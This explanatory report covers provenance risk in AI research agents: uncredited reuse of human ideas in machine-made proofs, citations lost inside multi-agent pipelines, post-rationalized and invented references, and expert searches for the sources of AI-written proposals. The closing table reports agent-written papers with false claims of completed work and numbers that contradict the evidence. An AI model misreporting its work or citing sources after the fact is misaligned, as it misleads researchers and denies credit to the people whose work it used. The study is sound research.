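# Provenance risk in AI research agents: when machine-made results reuse human work without credit

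## What provenance means in machine research

In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that an unreleased AI model found. One is a new limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as the model's own but that first appeared in Cohn and Miller's *Some Properties of Optimal Functions for Sphere Packing* (2016).

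The provenance of a research result is the record of where its ideas, text and data came from. Attribution is the part of that record that authors publish, by naming the people and works whose ideas they used. A mathematician who borrows a lemma usually remembers which paper it came from, or at least that it was borrowed. Sources are easier to lose track of when AI systems do the research. These systems learn from a vast number of papers, can read many more while they work, and may also learn from what researchers type into the same companies' products. A result can then rely on somebody's idea without anyone involved knowing. Provenance risk is the risk that machine-made results reuse human work in this way and that the people who publish them give no credit.

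### Research agents, training and retrieval

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, use the term "AI research agents" for AI tools that can perform research independently. Such a system plans and carries out research steps itself, usually with tools for searching, reading and running code. In September 2026, one such system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow an initially smooth flow to break down in finite time under a smooth external force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they produced 2.7 million messages on that one problem, which would take a person about a month to read at one message a second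 without stopping.

An AI research agent takes in human work both before and during a task. Before the task, training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The model keeps only those numbers. It may be able to reproduce a theorem, or even a paragraph, but nothing in the numbers works like a label linking the theorem to a particular paper. During the task, the agent retrieves documents from the live web, a stored copy of the web, or a paper database, and the text usually comes with its title and authors attached.

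Retrieval also leaves a trace in the run log, which stores an agent's prompts, searches, pages read, messages and outputs. An investigator with the log can check whether an agent opened a given paper. A summary of the run is weaker evidence. For OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a companion to the ten results, an AI model read the original chains of thought and the finished papers, then reconstructed how each proof arose. Its account helps readers follow the mathematics but can't replace the log, because the model chose what to include.

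### How human work gets in

Human work can enter a machine-made result in four ways: through pages the agent retrieves during the run, published work the model was trained on, private material that users gave to a product and that later became training data, and hints from people.

Retrieved pages are the easiest sources to trace. If an agent opened a paper and its proof then uses the paper's method, a complete log will record that the agent opened the paper. If the agents read a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI's did, they also couldn't have found anything in it that was published after the copy was made.

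There is much less evidence about training. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, said it "was surely used in training" OpenAI's models. Miller inferred this from the similarity between two passages and the small literature on the topic. This makes the claim plausible, but it is not a finding from the training data. Miller suggested that the reference might be missing either because OpenAI was careless or because the model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that OpenAI could no longer find the right citation.

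Mathematicians had raised the general problem two months earlier. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, states that models trained on published mathematics will frequently produce text without properly citing the human work they draw on. The declaration is a position statement and gives no figure for how often this happens.

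Researchers may paste private drafts, failed attempts and half-formed ideas into an AI product, and the company may later train on those conversations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated policy is not to train by default on what enterprise customers enter or receive, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Such training became an issue with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used OpenAI's products and had solved a closely related problem. OpenAI denied that anyone had accessed their data to find its proof, but said it could not rule out, "while unlikely," that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models.

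De-identified data is user data from which a company has removed names and account details. Removing them is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but it makes credit difficult, because the data may still contain a person's idea without the name needed to cite them.

Even a rumor can be a hint. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, had been solved. The rumor, together with a jump in their new model's performance, led them to try the model on all the open ones. They took the rumor to mean that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes, but later learned that the pair's result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The hint was partly wrong but still helped start the effort. The American Mathematical Society (2005), in its ethical guidelines,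 asks authors to credit even announced results, "because the knowledge that something is true or false is valuable." Knowing that a problem has been solved, for example, shows that it is worth the computing time.

Prompts can also contain hints about the answer. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof and other groups the versions that called for a disproof. Because the prompts covered every variant, their wording revealed little about which one was right, much less than a prompt containing only the right variant would have.

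The same work can also reach an agent by several routes. A ten-year-old preprint may be in both the training data and the stored copy of the web, so a result may depend on it even if the log has no record of an agent opening it.

### Copying, unconscious reuse and coincidence

When a new result overlaps with an old one, the simplest explanation is copied text, as when a student pastes two paragraphs of someone's introduction into a thesis without naming the source. Idea plagiarism is presenting another person's idea or method as one's own, even in entirely new words. *Plagiarism*, an article for medical writers, gives the example of a reviewer who takes the idea of a rejected paper and publishes a newly written article on it elsewhere.

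Disputes over AI proofs are mainly about ideas, and researchers agree less on whether using ideas without credit is plagiarism than on whether copying text is. In the survey *Do biomedical researchers differ in their perceptions of plagiarism across Europe?*, 98.6% of respondents regarded copying text from a publication without credit as plagiarism, compared with 83.4% for rephrasing another person's work without credit and 67.4% for using ideas from a publication without credit. Mathematicians might well answer differently, since an idea is often most of what a mathematical paper contains.

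"Missing citation" is a broader term for any case where a work uses or repeats an earlier one without naming it, whatever the cause. In its first announcement of the ten results, OpenAI said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." Yet one proof, which answers a long-standing question about the algebraic objects called groups, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the omission.

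People also reuse ideas without knowing it. In cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, a person encounters an idea, forgets the source and later takes the idea for their own. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes experiments by Stark and colleagues (2007) on what brings it on. Participants who had only imagined other people's ideas were no more likely than a control group to claim them later. Those who had worked on improving the ideas were substantially more likely to do so, even when the test made them think explicitly about the source. The finding may be relevant to machine research, where much of the work extends what others began, but it applies to language models only by analogy. Cryptomnesia is a failure of a person's memory for sources, and a model may never have stored the source in a usable form.

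Independent discovery means reaching the same idea with no access, direct or indirect, to the other party's work. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a non-Euclidean geometry around 1830 without knowing of the other. Two parties can be independent of each other and still rely on the same earlier work. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams in the Navier–Stokes affair relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, nobody may base a claim of independence on not knowing widely disseminated results. It is hard to argue that a model trained on much of a field's literature is independent of that literature, though it may be independent of somebody's unpublished draft.

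### The US federal definition of plagiarism

The Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in research that the US Public Health Service supports. It uses the definition of plagiarism in a Department of Health and Human Services regulation, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024): "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit." The definition covers ideas, processes and results as well as words, so taking them without credit is plagiarism even if the wording is new.

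Under the regulation, unattributed copying of sentences and paragraphs, verbatim or nearly so, counts as plagiarism if it materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. The definition excludes limited use of stock phrases for a common method, self-plagiarism, and disputes over authorship or credit, including those among former collaborators. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Institutions must apply this version of the regulation to allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026.

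The regulation covers biomedical and behavioral research with Public Health Service support, so it would not ordinarily apply to a mathematical proof funded by a company. But the American Mathematical Society's *Authorial Integrity Policy* quotes the same definition from the National Science Foundation, with the caution that no single definition is generally accepted. The society's ethical guidelines define plagiarism more narrowly, as the "knowing" presentation of another person's mathematical discovery as one's own. Under that wording, an author who did not know of a predecessor (an earlier human work that already contains the result or one of its key steps) has not plagiarized. The author has still neglected a duty if the predecessor was easy to find, because the guidelines also ask mathematicians to try to know the work related to their research.

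### What a citation does

The most familiar purpose of a citation is to give credit. The American Mathematical Society notes that a creator's career may depend on recognition of the work. It adds that correct attribution lets the community know when, where and sometimes how an original idea entered mathematics.

Citations also let readers check claims. When Cohn and Miller needed a formula that they described as "a short calculation," they referred readers to a numbered theorem in an earlier work. A reference list has traditionally been evidence about the authors too. Fortune (2026), in an article on fabricated references at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, described references as a way to show that authors have read and engaged with existing research. The list is weaker evidence of this when a model can generate it. Readers can discover a fabricated reference by searching for the paper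 and failing to find it. A missing reference is harder to detect because readers have nothing to search for, and usually only someone who already knows the earlier work will notice the omission.

Finally, citations show which parts of a paper come from earlier work and which are new. In machine-made results, this distinction affects both the standing of the people left uncredited and readers' judgments of what AI systems can do. Assembling a proof from known ideas with great persistence is evidence of a different ability from finding a new idea that a proof needs.

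### Correct, new and credited

Public arguments about AI results often mix up three questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and whether its authors have credited the work it uses. In a notice about the Leiden Declaration, the University of Edinburgh asked how anyone can tell a truly new AI proof from "a clever reformulation of existing work without proper attribution." This question combines novelty and attribution, which are separate issues because both new theorems and reformulations can have good or bad references.

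Correctness is now the easiest of the three to settle in mathematics. Lean is a computer program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. OpenAI released Lean certificates, which are proofs in a form that Lean can check, for its ten results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly translates the theorem they had in mind, and Alper and colleagues single out this translation as the difficult part. If the translation is correct, the certificate establishes that the theorem is true. The certificate is no evidence of the proof's origin, because Lean would accept the same file if every line came from a paper published in 2016.

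This has more or less happened, openly and with full credit. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions, and soon after, she and her collaborators did the same for 24 dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes how mathematicians and AI tools turned those proofs into computer-checked form. The checked proofs are correct, but the theorems were already ten years old, and nobody suggested that the machine had discovered them.

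To establish that a result is new, people or software must search the literature for predecessors, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the search. Some parts of a result may be new when others are not. OpenAI's limit on sphere packing is new, for example, but a step used to reach it was not. Credit can be due even when nobody copied anything. If an agent rediscovers a forgotten lemma, the people who publish the proof should cite the lemma's first author once they learn of the earlier paper. The citation recognizes who was first and does not imply copying. Alper and colleagues ask authors who use AI to look for such sources and to state in the publication where they could not find a satisfactory attribution.

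## How a source loses its citation inside a research agent

An author who wants to credit the work behind a machine-made result usually starts from the agent's reference list. In many current systems, several models contribute to that list. Each condenses what it receives and passes the summary on, and a source can drop out at each step.

Two published designs show how this happens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the research feature of Claude, the company's AI model. A lead agent splits up the user's question, subagents search the web in parallel, and a separate "CitationAgent" adds the references. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems with a similar division of labor, including Nvidia's AI-Q. A searcher condenses the search results, a researcher turns them into notes with citations, and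 an orchestrator writes the final report. These "deep research" systems write long cited reports, but an agent that reads the literature for a proof has to take many of the same steps.

### From the question to the reference list

The following example is invented. A common rule for scheduling factory jobs gives each job to the machine with the least work so far. The rule does badly when the longest jobs come last. In 2014, a computer scientist named Okafor published a paper that proposed shuffling the jobs first, so that the long ones are unlikely to end up together at the end. A 2021 survey by Lindqvist explains the method in one sentence, followed by the number 17, which refers to Okafor's paper in the reference list. Now a user asks a research agent for a better scheduling method.

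The lead agent breaks the question into tasks and writes instructions for the subagents. The instructions keep the topic but may leave out details of the user's prompt, including names. Anthropic found that when the instructions were short and vague, subagents misread their tasks or repeated each other's searches. Planning can also introduce ideas without a source. In MS-Agent, another system in the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the orchestrator writes its plan before any web search. If the plan already includes shuffling the jobs, the idea came from the prompt or from training, so the agent has no page to cite.

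A subagent then writes a search query and gets a ranked list of pages. AI-Q takes only the top three results for each query. Okafor's paper might come fourth, or it might describe the trick in words the query doesn't contain, while a recent survey or blog post ranks well. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which write pages to rank highly in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

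Agents often cite pages that they have barely read. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the records of two models with web search. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about 90 words. An excerpt that short could include Lindqvist's sentence and the number 17 but not the reference list at the end of the survey, so the agent would see the trick but not whose it was.

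Next, the researcher merges several excerpts into notes. The notes keep the claims but drop most of the wording, and a claim from one page can end up under the citation for another. In an AI-Q run, one sentence described a $1 billion AI investment by the accounting firm PwC and stated it as a percentage of the firm's annual fee income. The researcher cited only PwC's press release, which doesn't contain the percentage. The percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another article.

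Long runs can also lose sources because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but search results from early in the run may be lost. Subagents also condense their findings before sending them to the lead agent. Either step may keep the advice to shuffle the jobs but drop Lindqvist's name and the number 17. A label can also remain in a form that readers can't use. MS-Agent gives its research notes ID codes, and Hirsch and colleagues found final reports that cited notes by ID instead of the original documents.

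When the orchestrator writes the report, it may paraphrase a note and leave out the citation. One AI-Q note about Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep its major holdings included a link to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The final report kept the statement but dropped the link. Anthropic's CitationAgent could repair this kind of error because it receives the finished report together with the documents and looks for where citations belong. But if no subagent had retrieved Okafor's 2014 paper, CitationAgent could not add it, and would probably cite Lindqvist's survey, which does support the sentence.

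Hirsch and colleagues measured how often each component made a mistake. They ran the three systems on 20 research tasks, sampled the components' outputs and had a language model compare each output with the component's input text. A sentence in a summary, note or report counted as a mistake if the input text didn't support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if it lacked citations it should have carried over. An extracted passage counted as a mistake if it had lost necessary context.

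| What the component does | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizes one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizes several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writes research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembles the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Mistakes were rare when a component handled one page and common when it merged several. The choice of model also matters. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, often invented statistics. AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer mistakes than its researcher, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in those reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors. The automated labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 test sentences, so small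 differences in the table mean little.

### Why a model may write first and cite later

In these cases the agent had a source and lost it, but knowledge from training often comes without one, since the model keeps no labels that link ideas to papers. Okafor's trick might appear in the original paper, lecture notes, forum answers and code comments, but the model can learn the connection to Okafor only from texts that mention both. A model can therefore usually name the person who proved a famous theorem but may be unable to name the person who first published an obscure lemma. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they learned.

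A model can still combine likely author names, conferences and technical terms from a field into a citation that follows the usual format but refers to no real paper, according to *GhostCite* (2026).

Some research agents are designed to write a draft before adding citations. The system in *The AI Scientist* (2024) instructed its model to leave citations out of the first draft. It then had 20 rounds to search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for work to compare with the draft and for missing references. The later version, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), also compares search results with the manuscript over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) collects references before it starts writing but rewrites the related-work section after the full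 draft.

Human writers also search for papers after drafting, which can turn up work they should have known about. But a search at that stage looks for papers that match the finished text, and these may not be the papers the text came from.

### Supporting a sentence and naming its source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document helped cause the statement. Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. A reader who opens the page won't notice the problem, because the page does support the statement.

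To test whether a model chose its citations by matching words rather than using a document's content, researchers planted a few words from the model's own answer in a document that didn't answer the question, then asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, it had probably matched words. Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, did this in up to 57% of the cases they counted.

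In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model and a stricter count. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. Planting words this way moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with other web pages.

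These rates are lower than 57% partly because the counts differ. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim and checked whether the matching sentence cited the altered passage. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. All the models received five fixed passages and couldn't search for more, so the results may not carry over to an agent that chooses what to read. Some cases may also have a more innocent explanation, because a model that cites a passage containing the planted words could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

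A faithful citation can still fail to give scholarly credit. If an agent learns the shuffling trick from Lindqvist's survey and cites the survey, the citation is correct and faithful but doesn't name Okafor. If a model answers from memory, Wallat and colleagues argue that it should cite itself or give no citation. That is more honest towards a reader who wants to know where the answer came from, but Okafor still gets no credit.

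### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score citations with two measures that ALCE, a benchmark from 2023, helped make standard:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose the agent in the scheduling example writes these ten sentences, all of which need a citation:

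| | Sentence | Cited source | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factories use software to assign jobs to machines. | Textbook | Yes |
| 2 | Finding the best schedule can take too long. | Textbook | Yes |
| 3 | Many factories use quick approximate rules. | Industry report | Yes |
| 4 | One rule picks the machine with the least work. | Textbook; lecture notes | Yes; yes |
| 5 | It does badly when long jobs come last. | Lecture notes | Yes |
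| 6 | Shuffling the jobs first makes this unlikely. | Lindqvist's survey | Yes |
| 7 | Shuffling takes almost no computing time. | Lindqvist's survey | Yes |
| 8 | A manufacturer has published test data. | Data page | Yes |
| 9 | Shuffling cut delays by 12% on these data. | Data page | No |
| 10 | The largest test has 10,000 jobs. | Data page | Yes |

Nine of the ten sentences have full support, so citation recall is 90%. Ten of the eleven citations support their sentence, so precision is about 91%. If the agent deleted sentence 9, both scores would rise to 100% even though Okafor's paper would still be missing, because neither formula includes papers that should be on the list but aren't.

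The scores would also be the same whether the agent learned the trick from the survey or wrote it from memory and found the survey afterwards. A report that presented shuffling as a new idea might not lose points either, because evaluators first remove sentences that don't need a citation, and they could easily remove an author's claim about a new method.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Deep-research systems have done poorly even on these limited measures. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

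In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search on questions from a pool of 130. They opened each cited page and had a language model check whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims that passed the factual check ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who only clicks on the links would therefore overestimate how often the cited pages support the claims.

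More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. This is worrying for research agents, which may run for much longer than a system that answers a single question.

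Newer models still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues compared the main conclusions of reports from seven systems, including GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, with everything the reports cited. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited evidence. The scoring is partly subjective, and a human annotator agreed with 62% of the automated judge's findings of material overstatement.

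Invented references are a separate failure, and the easiest to count. An early test by Walters and Wilder, summarized in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses from ten commercial systems, most of them current in 2025. It counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed. The rate was 10.7% for deep-research agents and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. However, the study included only two deep-research agents, and their rates differed widely. Google's agent, which supplied most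 of the pair's addresses, had a rate of 13.3%, and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

Invented references also reach the published literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Typing errors and database gaps had left some references unmatched even before ChatGPT, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, mostly from people who use AI to write rather than from autonomous agents. Review caught few of them. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references were still in the journal versions.

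Invented references misdirect credit as well as mislead readers. Identifiable scientists named in them had, on average, 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found signs of a similar tilt toward prominent authors in the valid references of those papers. If AI tools tend to suggest well-known names, a little-known predecessor is at a disadvantage even when every reference is real.

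### What better engineering can fix

Many of these failures have practical remedies. Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. When they gave the orchestrator the original passages with their web addresses instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the gains are promising but not certain.

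Giving the model full documents helps too, at least if it is also instructed to match its claims to the evidence. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, the two changes together cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced the share much less.

Software can catch most invented web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three. Another option is to restrict what the model may cite. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni found in *Paper Pilot* (2026) that two commercial models fabricated up to 25% of their citations when they had to cover a topic without such limits. When rules tied every citation to approved evidence, the same models fabricated none and left visible placeholders where the evidence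 had gaps.

A placeholder would help in Okafor's case by prompting the human author to look for the source. But the model would first have to treat the trick as needing a citation. An agent could also follow the number 17 to the survey's reference list and open the 2014 paper. That works only if the agent found the survey and Lindqvist gave credit.

Yamada and colleagues try to catch overlap earlier, with a system that searches the literature before running experiments and discards ideas too similar to existing work. They still list uncredited reuse of other people's ideas among the risks of automated research. A similarity search can miss earlier work that uses different terms or is not in the database.

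A source is hardest to credit when the model learned its idea in training and no search connects that idea to its author. Better notes and prompts can't recover a link that the model never stored. Khalifa and colleagues trained models to associate each document's content with an identifier and then cite that identifier. The method worked on synthetic data, but developers would have to build it into training, so it can't help with models that are already trained. For those, investigators need outside tools that compare a model's output with its training data.

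## How often machine-written papers reuse uncredited work

To measure how often machine-written papers take their main idea from work they don't credit, experts in the field have to search for earlier papers that resemble them. Errors in reference lists show how credit can go missing, but not how often this happens. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had experts search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, and the experts found a close, uncredited source for about a quarter of them.

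### Looking for the source

The 50 documents included output released by earlier projects, such as The AI Scientist, and new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated. They asked 13 experts to look for existing work with the same methods and to score the similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one-to-one with the method in one or two earlier papers, a 4 meant that the model had assembled a significant part of the method from two or three earlier works, and a 1 meant that the document appeared completely novel.

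Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check the experts' claims. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 based only on matches that these researchers confirmed. Including the unconfirmed claims raises the total to 18 (36%). Most of the others resembled existing work to some degree, and only a small fraction seemed completely new.

One matched pair is about measuring a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Lin and colleagues published a method in 2023 that has the model answer the same question several times and measures how similar the answers are. It treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and calculates the uncertainty from the network's structure. If the answers form one tight cluster, the model's uncertainty is probably low. The AI-written proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty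 Quantification," has a model produce several lines of reasoning, scores how well they agree, links them in a "resonance graph" and derives the model's confidence from the graph. The main steps are the same, but the vocabulary is so different that someone who searched for "semantic resonance" would have little chance of finding Lin's paper.

Software was poor at detecting this kind of overlap. The copied documents had passed the originality checks built into the systems that wrote them. In controlled experiments, Gupta and Pruthi also found that automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching copied ideas. Detectors that compare wording can easily miss them, since a model can describe an old method in entirely new sentences. Keyword searches are unreliable too. The AI Scientist's novelty check relied on them and sometimes passed well-established techniques as original, including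 micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data.

### Why reviewers had called the same ideas novel

Experts who had reviewed the resonance proposal earlier had not thought it was a copy. The proposal came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 79 researchers review ideas for research on language models without knowing which ones were by AI. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. One reviewer of the resonance proposal knew of related work on agreement between answers but had never seen anyone build such a graph and use its properties to estimate uncertainty.

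The reviewers probably answered honestly. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper has no reason to suspect that it exists, so an idea that is new to the reviewer seems new to the field. The reviewers also had to score other qualities, such as feasibility and likely effectiveness, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts only had to look for a source.

The wording of the scale may matter too. The review form in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by Si and colleagues, encourages reviewers to search for related work but doesn't require it. The lowest novelty score is for ideas that are "essentially identical to many existing papers," and the next is for ideas where a reviewer can easily find multiple papers with nearly the same concept. An idea taken from one obscure paper fits neither description well, although Gupta and Pruthi would give it their top similarity score.

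In the follow-up, experts carried out the ideas and other researchers reviewed the finished projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the AI ideas lost their novelty advantage and the human projects were rated higher. This result casts doubt on the first ratings, but it isn't evidence of copying, because a copied idea can work very well.

Larger opinion surveys don't identify uncredited sources either. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. The scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, so overlap with earlier work could make an idea more popular. Adding more raters only improves the estimate of how novel the ideas seem to scientists.

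### Objections to the 24%

With only fifty documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, even if they were a random sample of what such systems write. The documents came from a handful of systems and were about machine learning, so they weren't a random sample of AI research in general. Experts told to find a source may also be too quick to accept a loose match, which is why the authors' confirmation is important. They may have missed some source papers too, and no confirmation step corrects for that.

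A more serious gap is that nobody ran the same search on comparable human proposals. Human researchers also reuse ideas and forget to cite them. The AI Scientist's team at the Japanese company Sakana AI responded that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make. That may be true, but without a human baseline neither side can show whether the machines were worse. A fair comparison would mix human and AI documents, hide which were which, and give the experts the same amount of time to check each one.

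People also disagree about what counts as the same idea. Gupta and Pruthi also matched a manuscript by The AI Scientist with work by Byeongjun Park, who researches image-generating models. Park thought the methods were very close, but not close enough to call the manuscript plagiarism. Scores of 4 are especially open to dispute because they describe a method that combines parts of two or three earlier papers, which could also be true of a good deal of respectable research. Such research is acceptable because it names those papers. The researchers who confirmed the matches are well placed to recognize their own methods, but they also have an interest in being credited.

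The missing credit is harder to interpret because the template that Si and colleagues gave their system has sections for the problem, motivation, method and experiments, but none for references. The system might have cited Lin's paper in a full article. The template only partly excuses the omission, because the motivation section is a natural place to name an earlier method, and manuscripts by The AI Scientist do have reference lists.

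The systems Gupta and Pruthi tested are also old now, dating from around 2024, and there is some reason to expect newer ones to behave differently. Evans found that models without step-by-step reasoning converged on a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider range. But *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) still found less variety in agents' ideas than in human papers from the same research areas. The agents scored 0.554 on its measure of breadth and the human papers 0.599, and different models often explored overlapping parts of an area. When many agents explore the same part of a field, they seem more likely to arrive at something already published. Neither study looked for the sources of the ideas, so neither can show whether the rate of uncredited reuse has gone up or down.

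### A reply without a source search

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, argue that better-organized agents are less prone to plagiarism. They attribute the problem to single-step prompting, where a model writes an idea in one go, and expect systems that break up a question, search, and criticize their own drafts to produce ideas further from existing work. Six experts rated five anonymous proposals, each from a different workflow. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average novelty was 4.17 for the two best workflows and 2.17 for a workflow that mainly criticized and revised its own drafts.

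This is weak evidence about plagiarism. With one proposal per workflow, a good score may reflect that proposal more than the workflow behind it. The experts rated how original the proposals seemed, the kind of judgment that had failed to reveal the source of the resonance proposal. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the plagiarism search or run any automated similarity check. Their description of the problem is also too narrow, because The AI Scientist, whose output was among the documents that Gupta and Pruthi tested, already worked in many steps.

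Gupta and Pruthi's paper won an Outstanding Paper award at a leading conference on language technology, according to the proceedings, but nobody appears to have published a replication of its search with newer agents.

### What was wrong with 114 of 135 papers

Two much larger studies came out in the fall of 2026, and their headline results could easily be mistaken for updates of the 24% figure. In the first, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checked the 135 resulting papers against the agents' code and records and found that 114 failed at least one integrity requirement.

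A paper can have several of the defects listed in the table. The last row comes from a separate checklist for scientific content, so it doesn't count towards the 114.

| Defect | Papers, out of 135 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | Description of the agent's own methods |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Reporting of the agent's own results |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Description of what the agent did |
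| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Fairness of the test |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Interpretation |
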